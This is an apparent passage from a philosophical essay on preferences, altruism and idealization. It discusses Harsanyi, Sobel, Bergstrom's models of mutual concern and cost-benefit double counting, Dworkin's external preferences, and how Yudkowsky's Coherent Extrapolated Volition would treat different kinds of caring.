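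In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron asks for drug B because he mistakenly believes it is the best treatment, but only drug A would help him. His informed preference is for A, so a doctor who recommends A is following Ron's own aim of getting well. Harsanyi applies the same test to addiction. If an addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he keeps giving in to the craving. If he concludes the opposite after equally careful thought, others have to accept that too.

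The helper has more say than these cases suggest. Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands repeatedly or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable, so somebody has to judge which preferences are genuine. Tomasik points out that there is more than one way to idealize a person's preferences and that different procedures may give very different results, so it matters whether Ben or someone else chooses the procedure.

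People can also be well informed and still want pointless things. In an example from John Rawls, a man's main aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* notes that he may accept that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and still want to keep counting. A sadist may likewise know exactly what his victim feels and still want to cause it.

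Tomasik discusses a harder case, a pig whose one overriding desire is for someone to torture it brutally. The desire grows during the torture, although the pig gets no pleasure from it. He suspects that most preferences like this would disappear under idealization. He also imagines an artificial mind in which a signal changes from negative to positive on its way from the emotional centre to the motivational centre, so that the creature seeks what it feels as agony. In that case, he would give most weight to what the emotional centre registers. That may be the kindest response, but it goes beyond correcting the creature's beliefs, because it means favouring one part of the creature's mind over another.

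### Counting only self-regarding preferences

Being informed doesn't limit people's concerns to their own lives either. Scanlon describes admiring a woman and wanting her struggles to end in success. Learning more about her might strengthen the wish, but if he has no other connection with her, her fate doesn't make his life better or worse. In Derek Parfit's example, someone meets a seriously ill stranger by chance and badly wants him to recover. It is hard to believe that she benefits if he recovers years later without her knowledge.

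Philosophers have tried to identify which desires bear on a person's welfare. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that couldn't happen at a given time unless the person existed then. This excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery but still includes too many others. As Barrett notes, someone can do her duty only if she exists, so fulfilling her desire to do it would count towards her welfare even when it required a great personal sacrifice.

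Barrett would count only what a person wants for her own sake. This covers more than her experiences, because people often want things to go well for their children or partners partly for their own sakes. On this account, the person who has the preferences sets the limit. Ann doesn't have to decide whether the wood is part of Ben's good, since that depends on whether he wants it for his own sake, for the town's or for nobody's in particular.

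Even so, it would be Ann's decision to help only with what Ben wants for his own sake. Sobel compares this to an overbearing waiter. A customer orders salad, and the waiter asks what he would want if health didn't matter. He says ice cream, and the waiter brings it. The customer did name ice cream, but he never agreed that the waiter should go by that answer. Barrett doesn't limit help this way. He can want a friend's campaign for a local ordinance to succeed, for the friend's sake, although he thinks the ordinance is pointless and knows the friend wants it for other people.

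There can be good reasons to leave some preferences out, as an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows. Iago wants a whole cake for himself, while Desdemona wants to divide it equally because that would be fair. If a third person chooses the division halfway between their wishes, Iago gets three-quarters and Desdemona gets only a quarter because she was fair-minded.

Sobel suggests an "autonomy principle", under which each person decides which of her informed preferences others should take into account, knowing how they will combine them with everyone else's. Desdemona could put forward her wish for cake and leave fairness to the procedure for combining preferences. Someone else might put forward the rainforest instead of her own career. Sobel admits that people might misstate their wishes to get a better result. The principle also doesn't exclude the sadists' wish about the desert,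 because they would put it forward.

### Excluding malice

Harsanyi thought we should disregard sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they belong to a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill and sympathy towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of sheer malice. In his view, someone with hostile feelings still belongs to the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality.

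This limit comes from the helper, since the sadist hasn't agreed to it. It is still consistent with preference autonomy, which concerns what is good for a person, not what others should do for him. It also isn't arbitrary if the helper started from goodwill, because she has goodwill towards the victim too. Only someone who meant to follow other people's preferences without bringing in any values of her own would find the limit hard to explain. But goodwill doesn't rule out the tennis balls or the paperclips, because someone can want them without wishing anyone harm.

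### Whether the owner has to be conscious

Clippy's preferences may seem worth some attention if we imagine it longing for more paperclips. We sympathize less if Clippy is only a mobile factory whose software turns raw material into paperclips and feels nothing, though the factory may pursue paperclips just as reliably. If satisfying preferences is what counts, it isn't obvious why feelings should matter.

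Without a limit like this, it is hard to know where to stop. We can predict what viruses, companies and forest fires will do by treating them as if they wanted things. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature. He thinks that talk of preferences normally refers to agents, especially conscious ones, but he doesn't draw a sharp line. He might give the thermostat an extremely small weight, and would rather frustrate ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He says that how far we extend the idea of a preference is up to our hearts, which leaves the helper to set the limit.

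One can also defend the view that consciousness matters by considering who has the desire. Ann wants Ben to get his meadow for his sake. If a factory has no point of view, she cannot want it to have its paperclips for anyone's sake. On this argument, consciousness matters because caring for someone requires someone to care for, and not because people happen to find feelings touching.

But this may apply only to care. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that there could be beings whose autonomy deserves respect even though nothing is good or bad for them, and explores what this would imply about consciousness and moral standing. Darwall's distinction between care and respect allows for such beings. They would have no welfare for us to promote, but we could still have a reason not to interfere with their plans.

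### How much an owner can ask for

Even when a preference counts, its strength may not determine how much others should do about it. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than adequate food, but it doesn't follow that his claim on others for help with the monument is as strong as his claim for help getting enough to eat.

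Thomas Nagel made a similar point about pain. Anyone has a reason to want his headache to stop, but not everyone has a reason to want him to climb Mount Kilimanjaro, however badly he wants to. Neither example depends on anyone being mistaken about the facts. The man may understand hunger very well, and the monument may be central to his life.

This limit reflects a view about what people can claim from each other. It doesn't come from the person who wants the monument, who may think nothing could be more urgent, and it need not come from a particular helper's tastes. Scanlon thought we seem to judge urgency by standards that don't rest solely on the preferences of those affected, but he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

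Sobel separates the size of a person's share from how she uses it. Others can refuse to enlarge her share to cover expensive wishes and still let her decide what to do with what she gets. If the town owes the monument-builder enough money for food, it could give him the money and let him buy stone. Officials who insisted on delivering groceries instead would promote his welfare over what he cares about most, and they wouldn't save any money. A friend might go further and help him carry the stone, though he couldn't demand that she do so.

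## When people's preferences are about one another's

So far Ann has cared about Ben, while Ben has cared mostly about oaks and meadows. Suppose Ben also cares about Ann. Then how well things are going by Ann's standards depends partly on how well they are going by Ben's, and vice versa. Because of this circularity, it isn't obvious that there is a definite answer for either of them.

### The arithmetic of mutual concern

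Let u_A stand for what Ann has apart from her concern for Ben, such as her health and her own projects, and let u_B stand for the same thing in Ben's case. U_A and U_B are their totals, which also include their concern for each other. If *a* is the weight Ann gives to Ben's total and *b* is the weight he gives to hers, then:

U_A = u_A + a·U_B

U_B = u_B + b·U_A

To solve these, we can replace U_B in the first equation with the right-hand side of the second:

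U_A = u_A + a·(u_B + b·U_A) = u_A + a·u_B + ab·U_A

Subtracting ab·U_A from both sides and dividing by 1 − ab gives Ann's total, and the same steps give Ben's:

U_A = (u_A + a·u_B) / (1 − ab)

U_B = (u_B + b·u_A) / (1 − ab)

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5, u_A is 6 and u_B is 3. Then U_A = 7.5 / 0.75 = 10 and U_B = 6 / 0.75 = 8. These numbers fit the original equations, since 6 plus half of 8 is 10, and 3 plus half of 10 is 8.

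The economist Theodore Bergstrom describes how a couple could arrive at such totals in a paper for EPA's *Valuing Environmental Health Risk Reductions to Children* (2003), the proceedings of a workshop that the US Environmental Protection Agency sponsored. Each partner notices the other's happiness after a short delay. If Ben's health improves, Ann sees that he is happier and becomes happier herself, which makes him happier still, and so on. Bergstrom calls this a hall of mirrors, a metaphor he takes from Miles Kimball. If Ann and Ben start with only what they have apart from each other, their totals develop like this:

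| Round | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 9.375 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.75 | 7.69 |
| In the long run | 10 | 8 |

The totals converge because each trip from Ann to Ben and back multiplies the reflected happiness by ab, which is 0.25 here. The sum 1 + ab + (ab)² + … equals 1 / (1 − ab), but only if ab is below 1. If ab is 1, the reflected happiness never shrinks and the totals grow without end. Above 1, they grow faster and faster, and the formula gives nonsense. With *a* and *b* both at 2, it gives Ann −4 and Ben −5, although both have good things in their lives and each is devoted to the other. Only the product has to stay below 1, so *a* could be 3 if *b* were 0.2.

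The limit is tighter in larger groups. Suppose three friends each give a weight of 0.5 to each of the other two. Adding their equations makes the sum of their totals equal to itself plus the sum of what they have apart from each other, so the equations have no solution unless that second sum is zero. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when systems like this have a unique solution for many people. One sufficient condition is that each person's weights on everyone else add up to less than 1.

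The loop doesn't change which outcomes Ann prefers, because it multiplies all her totals by the same factor, 1 / (1 − ab). If she cared only about u_B and ignored Ben's concern for her, her total would be 7.5 instead of 10, but she would rank outcomes the same way. But if Ben also cares about a third person, Carla, then Ann has some reason to help Carla even if they have never met, because Ann cares about Ben's total.

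### Caring about particular goods

The loop arises because Ann's equation contains Ben's total. If she cares about his safety instead, her equation is U_A = u_A + a·s_B, where s_B is how safe Ben is. Ben can care about her safety in the same way without creating a loop, because neither equation contains the other person's total.

Andersson and Lindberg (2008), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, use a model of this kind, in which a person's utility depends on her own wealth and chance of survival and on someone else's. A selfish person ignores the other person's wealth and survival. A *safety paternalist* cares whether he survives but not how much money he has. A *pure altruist* cares about both, and trades them off at the rate he would choose himself. If Ben thinks a slightly safer car is worth exactly $100, she counts it as worth exactly $100 to him. A *pure paternalist* also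 cares about the other person but ignores his preferences.

The pure altruist's concern is close to owner-referring, since she follows Ben's own ranking, whatever it is. The safety paternalist's is closer to direct concern, since she still wants him to wear a cycle helmet after he has decided he would rather not. The match isn't perfect, because these models usually cover only what happens to Ben himself. A pure altruist in this sense could respect all his choices about helmets and money and still not care about his oaks.

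Andersson and Lindberg tried to find out which kind of concern people have. In 1998 they sent questionnaires to 1,950 people in the Swedish city of Örebro, and 55 per cent replied. Some of the questionnaires described an imaginary device that would remove its user's risk of death or severe injury in city traffic, and asked whether the respondent would rent one for a relative or friend at a given price. Those who said yes then had to say whether they would instead buy a voucher for the same amount, which the other person could spend on the device or anything else. A pure altruist should be happy with the voucher, since it can also pay for the device, but respondents accepted it only at the lower prices.

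This suggests that many of them cared more about their friends' safety than about what their friends wanted. But people may also feel awkward giving someone a large voucher. In another result, respondents were willing to pay significantly less for a public programme that protects everyone than for a device that protects only the buyer. This fits safety paternalism badly, because someone who cares about other people's safety and not their money should pay more for the programme.

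### When concern for others counts as a benefit

The distinction matters for cost-benefit analysis, in which governments compare a project's cost with what people would pay for it. Concern for others can account for much of what they would pay. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

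Bergstrom argues that relying on the sum of these amounts can make everybody worse off. In his example, Alice and Bob share a home but keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month, they could rent a larger apartment with a study worth $100 to Alice and a lounge worth $100 to Bob. Because they are fond of each other, each would also pay $50 for the other to have a room. The benefits seem to add up to $300, which is more than the extra rent. But if they split the rent, Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, and because she cares about Bob, his equal loss makes the deal even worse for her. The $300 includes her pleasure in his lounge but leaves out her regret that he has to pay for it.

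Economists test whether a project is a potential *Pareto improvement*, meaning that its cost can be divided so that somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. Bergstrom shows that if everyone is a pure altruist, a project passes this test whenever the amounts people would pay for their own benefit alone, called its private values, add up to more than its cost. Everyone can then pay less than their private value, and nobody who wishes the others well will object to their gains.

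A project can also pass without meeting this condition, because someone may gladly accept a loss for the sake of a person she loves. If Ann would be happier after giving Ben $100, a scheme that transfers the money and burns one extra dollar could please them both, even though burning the dollar does no good. Bergstrom therefore also considers situations in which no transfer of money alone would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. He assumes that people's private gains don't accelerate as they get more, that their concern for each other favours balanced outcomes over extreme ones, and that each further unit of a public good costs at least as much as the one before. Under these conditions, if people's private values for a little more of the good add up to less than the cost of providing it, no increase can be a potential Pareto improvement.

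Paul Milgrom also held, in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), that analysts should add up only private values. Bergstrom reports that another economist, Michael Hanemann, objected that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the $300, because Alice's legitimate concern for Bob is a reason for her to turn down the apartment.

The result changes if people don't care what others pay. Suppose Alice and Bob are buying safety equipment for their separate cars at the same prices, and each cares about the other's safety but not about the other's money. Each pays $125, gets $100 worth of safety and values the other's added safety at $50. Both prefer this $150 benefit to keeping their money, so $300 is the right total. In *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, Jones-Lee (1991) showed that, within a utilitarian framework,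 analysts should count what people would pay for others' safety in full if and only if their concern is exclusively for safety. Jones-Lee (1992) extended the analysis to more kinds of concern in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*. Ignoring altruism undervalues life if people care mainly about others' safety and overvalues it if they care mainly about others' wealth, as Long explains in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*.

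Whether concern for others counts depends on whether it also covers what those others have to pay. If it does, it adds to both the benefits and the costs. This is why paternalistic concern can count when respectful concern doesn't. Paternalism alone doesn't make concern count, since Andersson and Lindberg report that private values are also enough when everyone is a pure paternalist.

An oak wood is harder to assess than a safety device. If Ann cares about the oaks for their own sake, what she would pay to keep them is part of her own private value. If she wants them only because Ben does, her answer partly repeats his. Asking people what they would pay to save the wood doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Bergstrom describes a follow-up study in which researchers asked people why they would pay to restore animal populations. About 40 per cent said they wanted to do their fair share,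 while others mentioned the pleasure of knowing the animals would continue to exist or of giving to a good cause.

### Double counting

A utilitarian who adds up people's totals has a similar problem. Adding the two solutions gives:

U_A + U_B = ((1 + b)·u_A + (1 + a)·u_B) / (1 − ab)

What Ben has apart from Ann now has a weight of 1 + *a*, where *a* is Ann's concern for him. This is harmless in the earlier example because Ann and Ben care about each other equally. Their totals add up to 18, twice the 9 that they have apart from each other.

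The distortion appears when concern is one-sided. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, so that Ann cares about Ben but he doesn't care about her. Ann's total is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 and Ben's is 3. The sum is 10.5, which equals u_A + 1.5·u_B, so Ben's good counts one and a half times and Ann's counts once. If ten people cared about Ben as Ann does and he cared about none of them, his good would count six times.

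Ann could lose out if her concern for Ben is counted. Suppose a prize would be worth 4 to her and 3 to Ben. Giving it to Ann raises the sum of their totals by 4. Giving it to Ben raises his total by 3 and, because she cares about him, hers by 1.5, so the sum rises by 4.5 and he gets the prize. Ann would rather have had it herself, since her total would have risen by 4 instead of 1.5.

One could reply that if Ben's success makes Ann happier, her happiness is a real benefit and ought to count. Kimball-Stanley (2018) argues similarly in *The "Relationship Premium"* that what happens to people can separately harm or benefit those close to them. If Ben is in hospital, Ann may lose sleep and have to take time off work. These losses are hers, so they belong in u_A, and including them doesn't count Ben's illness twice. But if she simply wants him to do well for his own sake, counting her wish counts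 the same good twice. In practice, her own gains and losses are hard to separate from her wish for him, since people who want someone to do well are usually pleased when he does.

### Dworkin's argument against external preferences

Ronald Dworkin thought this kind of double counting was unfair, so he wanted politics to count only people's preferences about their own enjoyment. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he called these preferences *personal* and preferences about what other people get *external*. He argued that counting external preferences undermines the equal weighting of everyone's wishes that makes utilitarianism seem fair, because how much someone gets then depends partly on what other people think of him or his way of life.

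His clearest example is a scarce medicine. If many racists want a white patient to have it rather than a black patient who needs it more, counting their wishes makes the black patient's treatment depend on their contempt for him. In the equations, this contempt is a negative weight. If Ann dislikes Ben and *a* is −0.5, his good counts only half as much as it otherwise would. If three people disliked him this much, his weight would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and harming him would increase the sum.

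Dworkin thought kind preferences were a problem too. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, the swimmers benefit from those people's preferences as well as their own. Officials often can't separate personal preferences from external ones, and Dworkin thought this was also a reason for individual rights that a majority can't override.

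The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979) that this isn't double counting. If a non-swimmer votes for the pool, the town counts her once and each swimmer once. Leaving out her vote would treat her as less than one person.

Hart's reply works well for votes, since each person has only one. The sum of totals is different because Ann's love for Ben adds to the amount being counted. We could fix this by giving everyone an equal say, one unit each, to divide as they like, but kind people would still lose out to people who think only of themselves. If Ann keeps two thirds of her unit and gives a third to Ben, who keeps all of his, then his good has a weight of 4/3 and hers 2/3. The prize now counts 2.67 if she gets it and 4 if Ben does, which is even worse for Ann than before.

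It would probably be better to let people decide which of their preferences others should count, as Sobel suggested. The non-swimmer presumably wants the town to count her support for the pool, while Ann could withhold her concern for Ben when the prize is at stake. Excluding all external preferences takes this choice away from them, and would leave Bob, who mostly wanted pleasure for Sally, with very little to ask for. Ruling out the racists' preferences doesn't require going that far, because one can exclude only malicious preferences, as Harsanyi did. But Sobel's suggestion needs that exclusion too, since the racists would insist on having their wishes counted.

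### A city of saints

Some combinations of concern for others don't lead to a single answer. In a case Philip Trammell described in 2018, everyone in a city is a saint who wants only what the group's overall ranking recommends. But that ranking is supposed to come from the residents' own rankings, so their preferences don't settle what it should recommend.

Suppose the group's ranking is the average of everyone's. If it puts the meadow first, all the saints put the meadow first, and so does their average. The same is true of the wood or a car park, so any ranking is consistent with the saints' preferences, and nothing in the city favours one over another. A couple choosing a restaurant has the same problem if each wants to go wherever the other would like to go. In the equations for Ann and Ben, this happens when *a* and *b* are both 1 and neither has any good apart from the other's. Any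 pair of equal totals is then a solution.

The problem disappears if even one resident has wishes of her own. Let *U* be the score that the group's ranking gives to some outcome, and *v* the score from the one resident who isn't a saint. In a city of 100 people, U = (99·U + v) / 100, so U = v. The saints have in effect abstained, so she gets her way on everything, as she would in a city of a million. This may be what the saints want if she asks for a park, but they would defer to her just as much if she wanted a monument to herself. If the saints also had some wishes of their own, however weak, these would influence the result.

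A resident who always wants the opposite of the group's ranking causes a different problem. If she is the only resident and the ranking must put either the wood or the meadow first, neither ranking is stable, because she will always want the other one. If ties are allowed, a tie is stable, because reversing it leaves it unchanged.

### Someone who wants his life to go badly

On some theories of welfare, even whether one person's life goes well can have no consistent answer. According to Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, the philosopher Fred Feldman seems to have been the first to point this out in print. Bradley starts with a simple theory on which satisfying a desire improves a person's life by the strength of the desire, and frustrating it worsens his life by the same amount. In Bradley's example, Epimenides has just two desires. He wants an apple with a strength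 of 5 and doesn't get one, which counts as −5. He also wants, with a strength of 10, that his life go badly.

If the second desire is satisfied, his life is worth −5 + 10 = +5, so it goes well and the desire isn't satisfied. If the second desire is frustrated, his life is worth −5 − 10 = −15, so it goes badly and the desire is satisfied. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so this theory can't consistently assign a value to his life.

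One reply is that only desires about one's own desires cause trouble, and we should ignore them. Bradley objects that some of them matter. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and it seems good for her if she succeeds. Another reply excludes irrational or unworthy desires, but wanting one's life to go badly need not be either. Someone who has done terrible things may want his life to go badly out of a sense of justice, and we might think better of him for it.

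Excluding desires about one's whole life doesn't help either. Bradley imagines living for only two days, with one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. If Tuesday's desire is satisfied, Tuesday goes well. That satisfies Wednesday's desire, so Wednesday goes well too, which frustrates Tuesday's desire. If Tuesday's desire is frustrated, Wednesday's is too, so Wednesday doesn't go well and Tuesday's desire is satisfied.

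The same loop can arise between two people. Suppose Ann's only desire is that Ben's life not go well, and Ben's only desire is that Ann's life go well. The reasoning is the same with Ann in place of Tuesday and Ben in place of Wednesday, and there is no consistent answer. If each wished the other well, there would be two consistent answers, since both lives could go well or both could go badly.

The philosopher Chris Heathwood, who defends a desire theory, had already argued that the problem isn't specific to theories of welfare. Someone could want more of his desires, weighted by strength, to be frustrated than satisfied, and whether he gets this can be paradoxical whatever we think welfare is. Bradley answers that the paradox still counts against the desire theory. Wanting one's life to go badly seems like an ordinary if unhappy wish, and it becomes paradoxical only if we assume that welfare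 depends on satisfied desires or something similar, such as true beliefs. A simple theory that equates welfare with pleasure avoids the paradox, because pleasure then counts whether or not what someone is pleased about is true.

The paradox also depends on the desire being all or nothing. Suppose Epimenides gained one point from his second desire for every point by which his life fell below zero. If *W* is the value of his life, then W = −5 − W, so W = −2.5. His life would be moderately bad, and worse if he minded, but that isn't paradoxical. This doesn't refute Bradley, since people can have all-or-nothing desires, but the equations for Ann and Ben avoid the paradox because their concern comes in degrees.

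### Which kinds of concern produce loops

Direct concern doesn't normally produce a loop. If Ann values the oaks and Ben values the meadow, neither needs to know what the other wants to work out their own preference. The same goes for paternalistic concern for someone's health or safety. But a loop can arise when what Ann has come to value through Ben is itself a fact about preferences. If Ben most wants Ann to get what she wants, and she adopts that wish, she now wants to get what she wants, which doesn't determine what she wants done with the wood.

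When concern is conditional, each person's condition can depend on what the other wants. If Ann wants the wood only while Ben does, and he wants it only while she does, they might both want it or neither might. If Ben instead likes to be different and wants it only while Ann doesn't, there is no stable answer. They could keep changing their minds until the council decides.

Owner-referring concern produces a loop whenever it is mutual and covers everything the other person wants. The loop is harmless if the concern comes in degrees, the weights are small enough and both people also want other things. Impersonal concern for satisfaction can produce a loop with only one person. If Ann wants everyone's preferences to be satisfied, that includes this preference itself, and if she wants nothing else, she is one of Trammell's saints.

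Ann can break the loop by considering only what Ben wants apart from his concern for her. When each can care more or less about the other, as in the equations, this doesn't change how she ranks the outcomes. In other cases, she may end up ignoring what matters most to him, for instance if he wants her to finish her degree more than he wants anything for himself. The same approach would also give two people a starting point if what each would want after reflection depended on what the other would want.

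## What extrapolation does to each kind of caring

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

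This volition is easy to work out because knowing where the diamond is would hardly change Fred. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. The possible future Freds would probably give different answers, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them. But even today's Fred wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips.

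### From decisions to volitions

Yudkowsky's extrapolation changes people in four ways:

- They know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more the people they wish they were.
- They have grown up farther together. People change by living and arguing with each other, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate someone as if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell.

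Fred's plan to kill a man called Steve illustrates the third change. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone, and this hope would grow stronger over the years. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

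Extrapolation doesn't always give a clear answer. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for how unpredictable a volition is and *muddle* for how far it contradicts itself. Someone is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, he would need a lot of education and argument first, as Fred would about Steve. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

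If people's extrapolated volitions were too chaotic, the AI would stop or consult its programmers. Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had confused a first procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a nice place to live, and he decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs belonged mainly to the description.

Arbital's later list of changes covers knowledge, arguments, and self-knowledge with some increase in self-control, but it has no separate item for growing up together. The omission could matter for Ann and Ben, because growing up together was the change in which they would influence each other.

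### Ann's wish for the wood

Fred wanted box A only as a means to the diamond. Once he learns where the diamond is, he stops wanting box A but still wants the diamond. The same reasoning seems to apply if Ben has switched from the wood to the meadow and Ann hasn't heard, although neither Yudkowsky's essay nor the Arbital article discusses a wish that depends on a belief about what somebody else wants.

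If Ann's concern is owner-referring, the wood is like box A, because she wants to save it in the belief that this would get Ben what he prefers. Once she learns that it wouldn't, she wants to save the meadow instead.

If her concern is direct, Ben's change of mind makes no difference, because she values the wood itself. Other facts could still make a difference, for example if she learned that the oaks have a fatal disease, or that the wood she has been defending is really a timber plantation.

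If her concern is conditional, she also stops wanting the wood, but for a different reason than Fred's. She valued the oaks as an end, so what she has learned changes her ends rather than showing her that she chose the wrong means.

Some philosophers would let information change less than this. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses the proposal that information should only show people better means to ends they already have. An AI that followed this proposal might leave Ann wanting the wood after Ben had lost interest, and so treat her conditional concern as direct, unless it counted the condition as part of her end. Sobel himself allows information to change ends too. He argues that if a person would lose a desire once they saw its object accurately, the desire is only for the object as they falsely imagine it. If Ann pictured the wood as a place Ben loves, her desire was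 not for the wood as it now is.

The other changes can affect Ann's attitudes too. The table shows some likely effects, assuming that Ben has switched to the meadow.

| Change | Direct concern | Conditional concern | Owner-referring concern | Impersonal concern for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Ann still wants the wood, unless she learns something bad about it. | She stops wanting the wood. | She wants the meadow. | She wants whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. |
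| Thinking longer and better | She may find that she cares about wildlife in general and not oaks in particular. | She may ask why her love of oaks should depend on Ben. | She has to decide which of Ben's preferences count. | She has to decide whose preferences count and how to compare them. |
| Being more the person she wishes she were | She may give up the wood if she only took it up to impress Ben. | It may become direct if she wishes she had tastes of her own. | It may grow if she wishes she were a better friend. | It may grow if she wishes she were fairer. |
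| Growing up farther with others | Ben may talk her out of it. | It depends on where Ben ends up. | She follows Ben. | She follows everyone. |

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that value depends on our desires should want to improve those desires first. We clean a watch so that it will show the correct time, and we wouldn't have this reason to clean it if the time were simply whatever the watch showed. Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. The organizers can have people cleanse their palates and try the flavours in different orders, which helps them know what each flavour is like, without assuming that there is a right answer about which is best.

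The watch example seems to fit owner-referring concern quite well, though neither philosopher applies it that way. Ann is trying to match something outside herself, Ben's preferences, and she can get them wrong, so correcting her wish for the wood needs no special defence. Extrapolating a direct concern for oaks does need a defence, such as Sobel's, unless there are independent facts about how valuable oaks are.

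### Recording wishes or modelling people

When someone asked whether the AI would treat people's volitions as a data set and look for trends, Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of a detailed model of each mind. The AI would use it to estimate what would happen if you gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or had fifty years for your opinions to develop. He doesn't compare how looking for trends and modeling each mind would treat concern for other people, but the two methods could give opposite results.

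Suppose Ben has ten friends who want the wood only because they think he does. He switches to the meadow and tells nobody. An AI that recorded the outcome each person now wants would find ten people for the wood and one for the meadow. It would keep the wood, although all ten friends would switch to the meadow if they knew Ben had. An AI that modelled each friend learning of Ben's change of mind would find eleven people for the meadow. It would then have to decide whether to give Ben's wish eleven times the weight, which is the problem of double counting again.

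If the friends had come to love the oaks, the record would be right and a good model would match it. A list of outcomes works for direct concern, but it can't show which kind of concern people have, because the entry is "the wood" in every case. One could add *de dicto* entries, such as "that Ben get what he prefers", and have the AI look up Ben's own entry. This would capture owner-referring concern as long as people could report it accurately. Conditional concern would need entries with conditions attached. The model works without these additions because each friend's response to the news shows which attitude he has.

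The model might also have to decide something that was previously undecided. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of Clippy, the paperclip-loving agent, with a "utility function slot" in which its programmers have written its goal. We could make this Clippy more intelligent and check that the goal in the slot hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, habits and beliefs. On the theory he examines, their values just are whatever the right kind of idealization produces.

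If that is true, there may be no fact about whether some of Ben's friends care about the wood directly until something makes them choose. A friend might put the wood first if she heard the news while walking under its oaks, and Ben first if he told her over dinner. This is plausible for someone who has never had to think about it, but not for all of his friends, because many people know that they are helping only for a friend's sake.

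### Which of Ben's preferences count

Even if Ann clearly wants Ben to get what he prefers, she may not know which of his preferences she means. Suppose he now wants the meadow, but would go back to the wood if he knew that the meadow would flood every winter, and after decades of further thought would want people to leave the site alone. Her wish could refer to his present preference, his informed preference or his extrapolated one.

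In ordinary life, Yudkowsky recommends extrapolating a friend's wishes no further than the friend would readily agree to. People are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. On this advice, Ann should tell Ben about the flooding and accept his answer, rather than let brambles take over because a wiser Ben would have liked them.

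Yudkowsky thinks an AI needs different precautions. He wouldn't say he had helped Fred by giving him a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous but granted it anyway when Fred insisted.

The extrapolated Ann is Ben's friend but knows what the AI knows. If she had followed his present wishes only because she might misjudge him, she would now have reason to follow his extrapolated ones instead. But if she had followed them because she respects him as someone who runs his own life, knowing more about him wouldn't give her a reason to overrule him. So whether her concern moves from the actual Ben's preferences to the extrapolated Ben's may depend on how much of it comes from care and how much from respect.

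She may also doubt whether the extrapolated Ben is still her friend. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons he can't explain to ordinary Joe, and he says creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has in effect become an alien. Ann would have the same difficulty with a galaxy Ben, and she could also ask why she should care what he wants. She became fond of a man who walks under oaks, and that doesn't commit her to the plans of everyone he could become.

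This resembles a dispute about *ideal-adviser theories*, which hold that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Sobel argued in 1994 that a person has many such advisers, because her outlook changes over time, and that they may contradict each other. An adviser used to a far better existence might even think that the actual person would be better off dead, and Ann would be a poor friend if she acted on that opinion.

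Sobel, Connie Rosati and others also doubted that one adviser could know what every option would be like. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience a first kiss the way someone who had never kissed anyone would. Similarly, a Ben who had spent fifty years beside the meadow might not be able to judge what his first spring there would be like.

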